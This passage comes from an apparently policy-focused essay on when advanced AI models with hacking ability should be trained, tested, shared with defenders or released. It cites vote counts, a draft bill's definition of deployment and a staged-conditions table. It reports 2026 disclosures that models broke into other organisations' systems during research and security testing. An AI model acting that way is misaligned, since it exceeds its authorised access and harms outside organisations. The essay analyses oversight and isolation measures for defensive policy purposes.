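A strong agency that judges whether enough has been hardened could be dangerous too. In *Locked Down*, Leicht expects governments to take control of advanced AI because the security risks are real, but fears that intelligence agencies or capricious political appointees could end up controlling it. Requiring the agency to go to court, and publishing every score, would reduce the danger.

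Congress is unlikely to pass a strong law soon. Wiblin, in *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, counts at least 250 Democrats in the new House and 56 in the Senate. He thinks a bill could get the 60 Senate votes it needs to pass. Overriding a presidential veto would take 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate, which is more than the Democrats have. Wiblin sees better prospects for measures that both parties support, such as making companies protect their weights from theft before they train stronger models. That would be a kind of hardening condition, but it would cover only the AI companies' own computers.

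### Which step should wait?

The Observer opinion article *Dario Amodei Wants to Pace A.I* (2026) argues that companies should keep developing models and wait only before releasing them. It compares AI models to new drugs, which laboratories study freely but must test before sale.

The events of 2026 count against applying the test only before commercial release. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* lists disclosures by OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google between July and September that their models had broken into other organisations' systems, several of them during security tests. MacCarthy and Beier (2026), in *It's Time to Regulate the AI Development Process*, stress that these incidents happened during research and testing, not commercial use. A drug in the laboratory does not reach outsiders on its own, as these models did, yet regulators control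 drug trials as well as sales.

A condition on public release would not have covered these incidents, because nobody was releasing anything at the time. Many legal definitions have the same gap. *The Frontier Act* (Office of Rep. Trahan, 2026), a bill drafted in July, defines deploying a model as making it available to a third party, and excludes access that is mainly for developing or evaluating it. Under that definition, a company could run a model internally or give it to outside testers without deploying it.

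A hardening test could add to the danger, because people have to run the withheld model and have it carry out attacks. In the illustration, the copies of waterworks would need to be physically separate from real networks, and somebody would have to check this before the first attempt.

Each step therefore needs a different condition:

| Step | What it should wait for |
|---|---|
| Training | Protection of the weights against theft |
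| Internal use and testing | Isolation and monitoring that outsiders have checked |
| Access for vetted defenders | Identity checks and secure accounts |
| Public access to the full hacking ability | Working safeguards, and a hardening condition with a maximum delay |
| Publishing the weights | The same hardening condition, with a longer maximum delay |

Defenders should get the model first, because they need it to do the hardening. Holding back only the model's hacking ability would also fit the advice in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, by Fist, Khan and colleagues. The paper recommends that any slowdown target only work that could cause serious and irreversible harm, and not restrict the spread of existing AI.

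A maximum delay is hardest to justify for published weights, because the company could not withdraw them if attacks surged on day 181.
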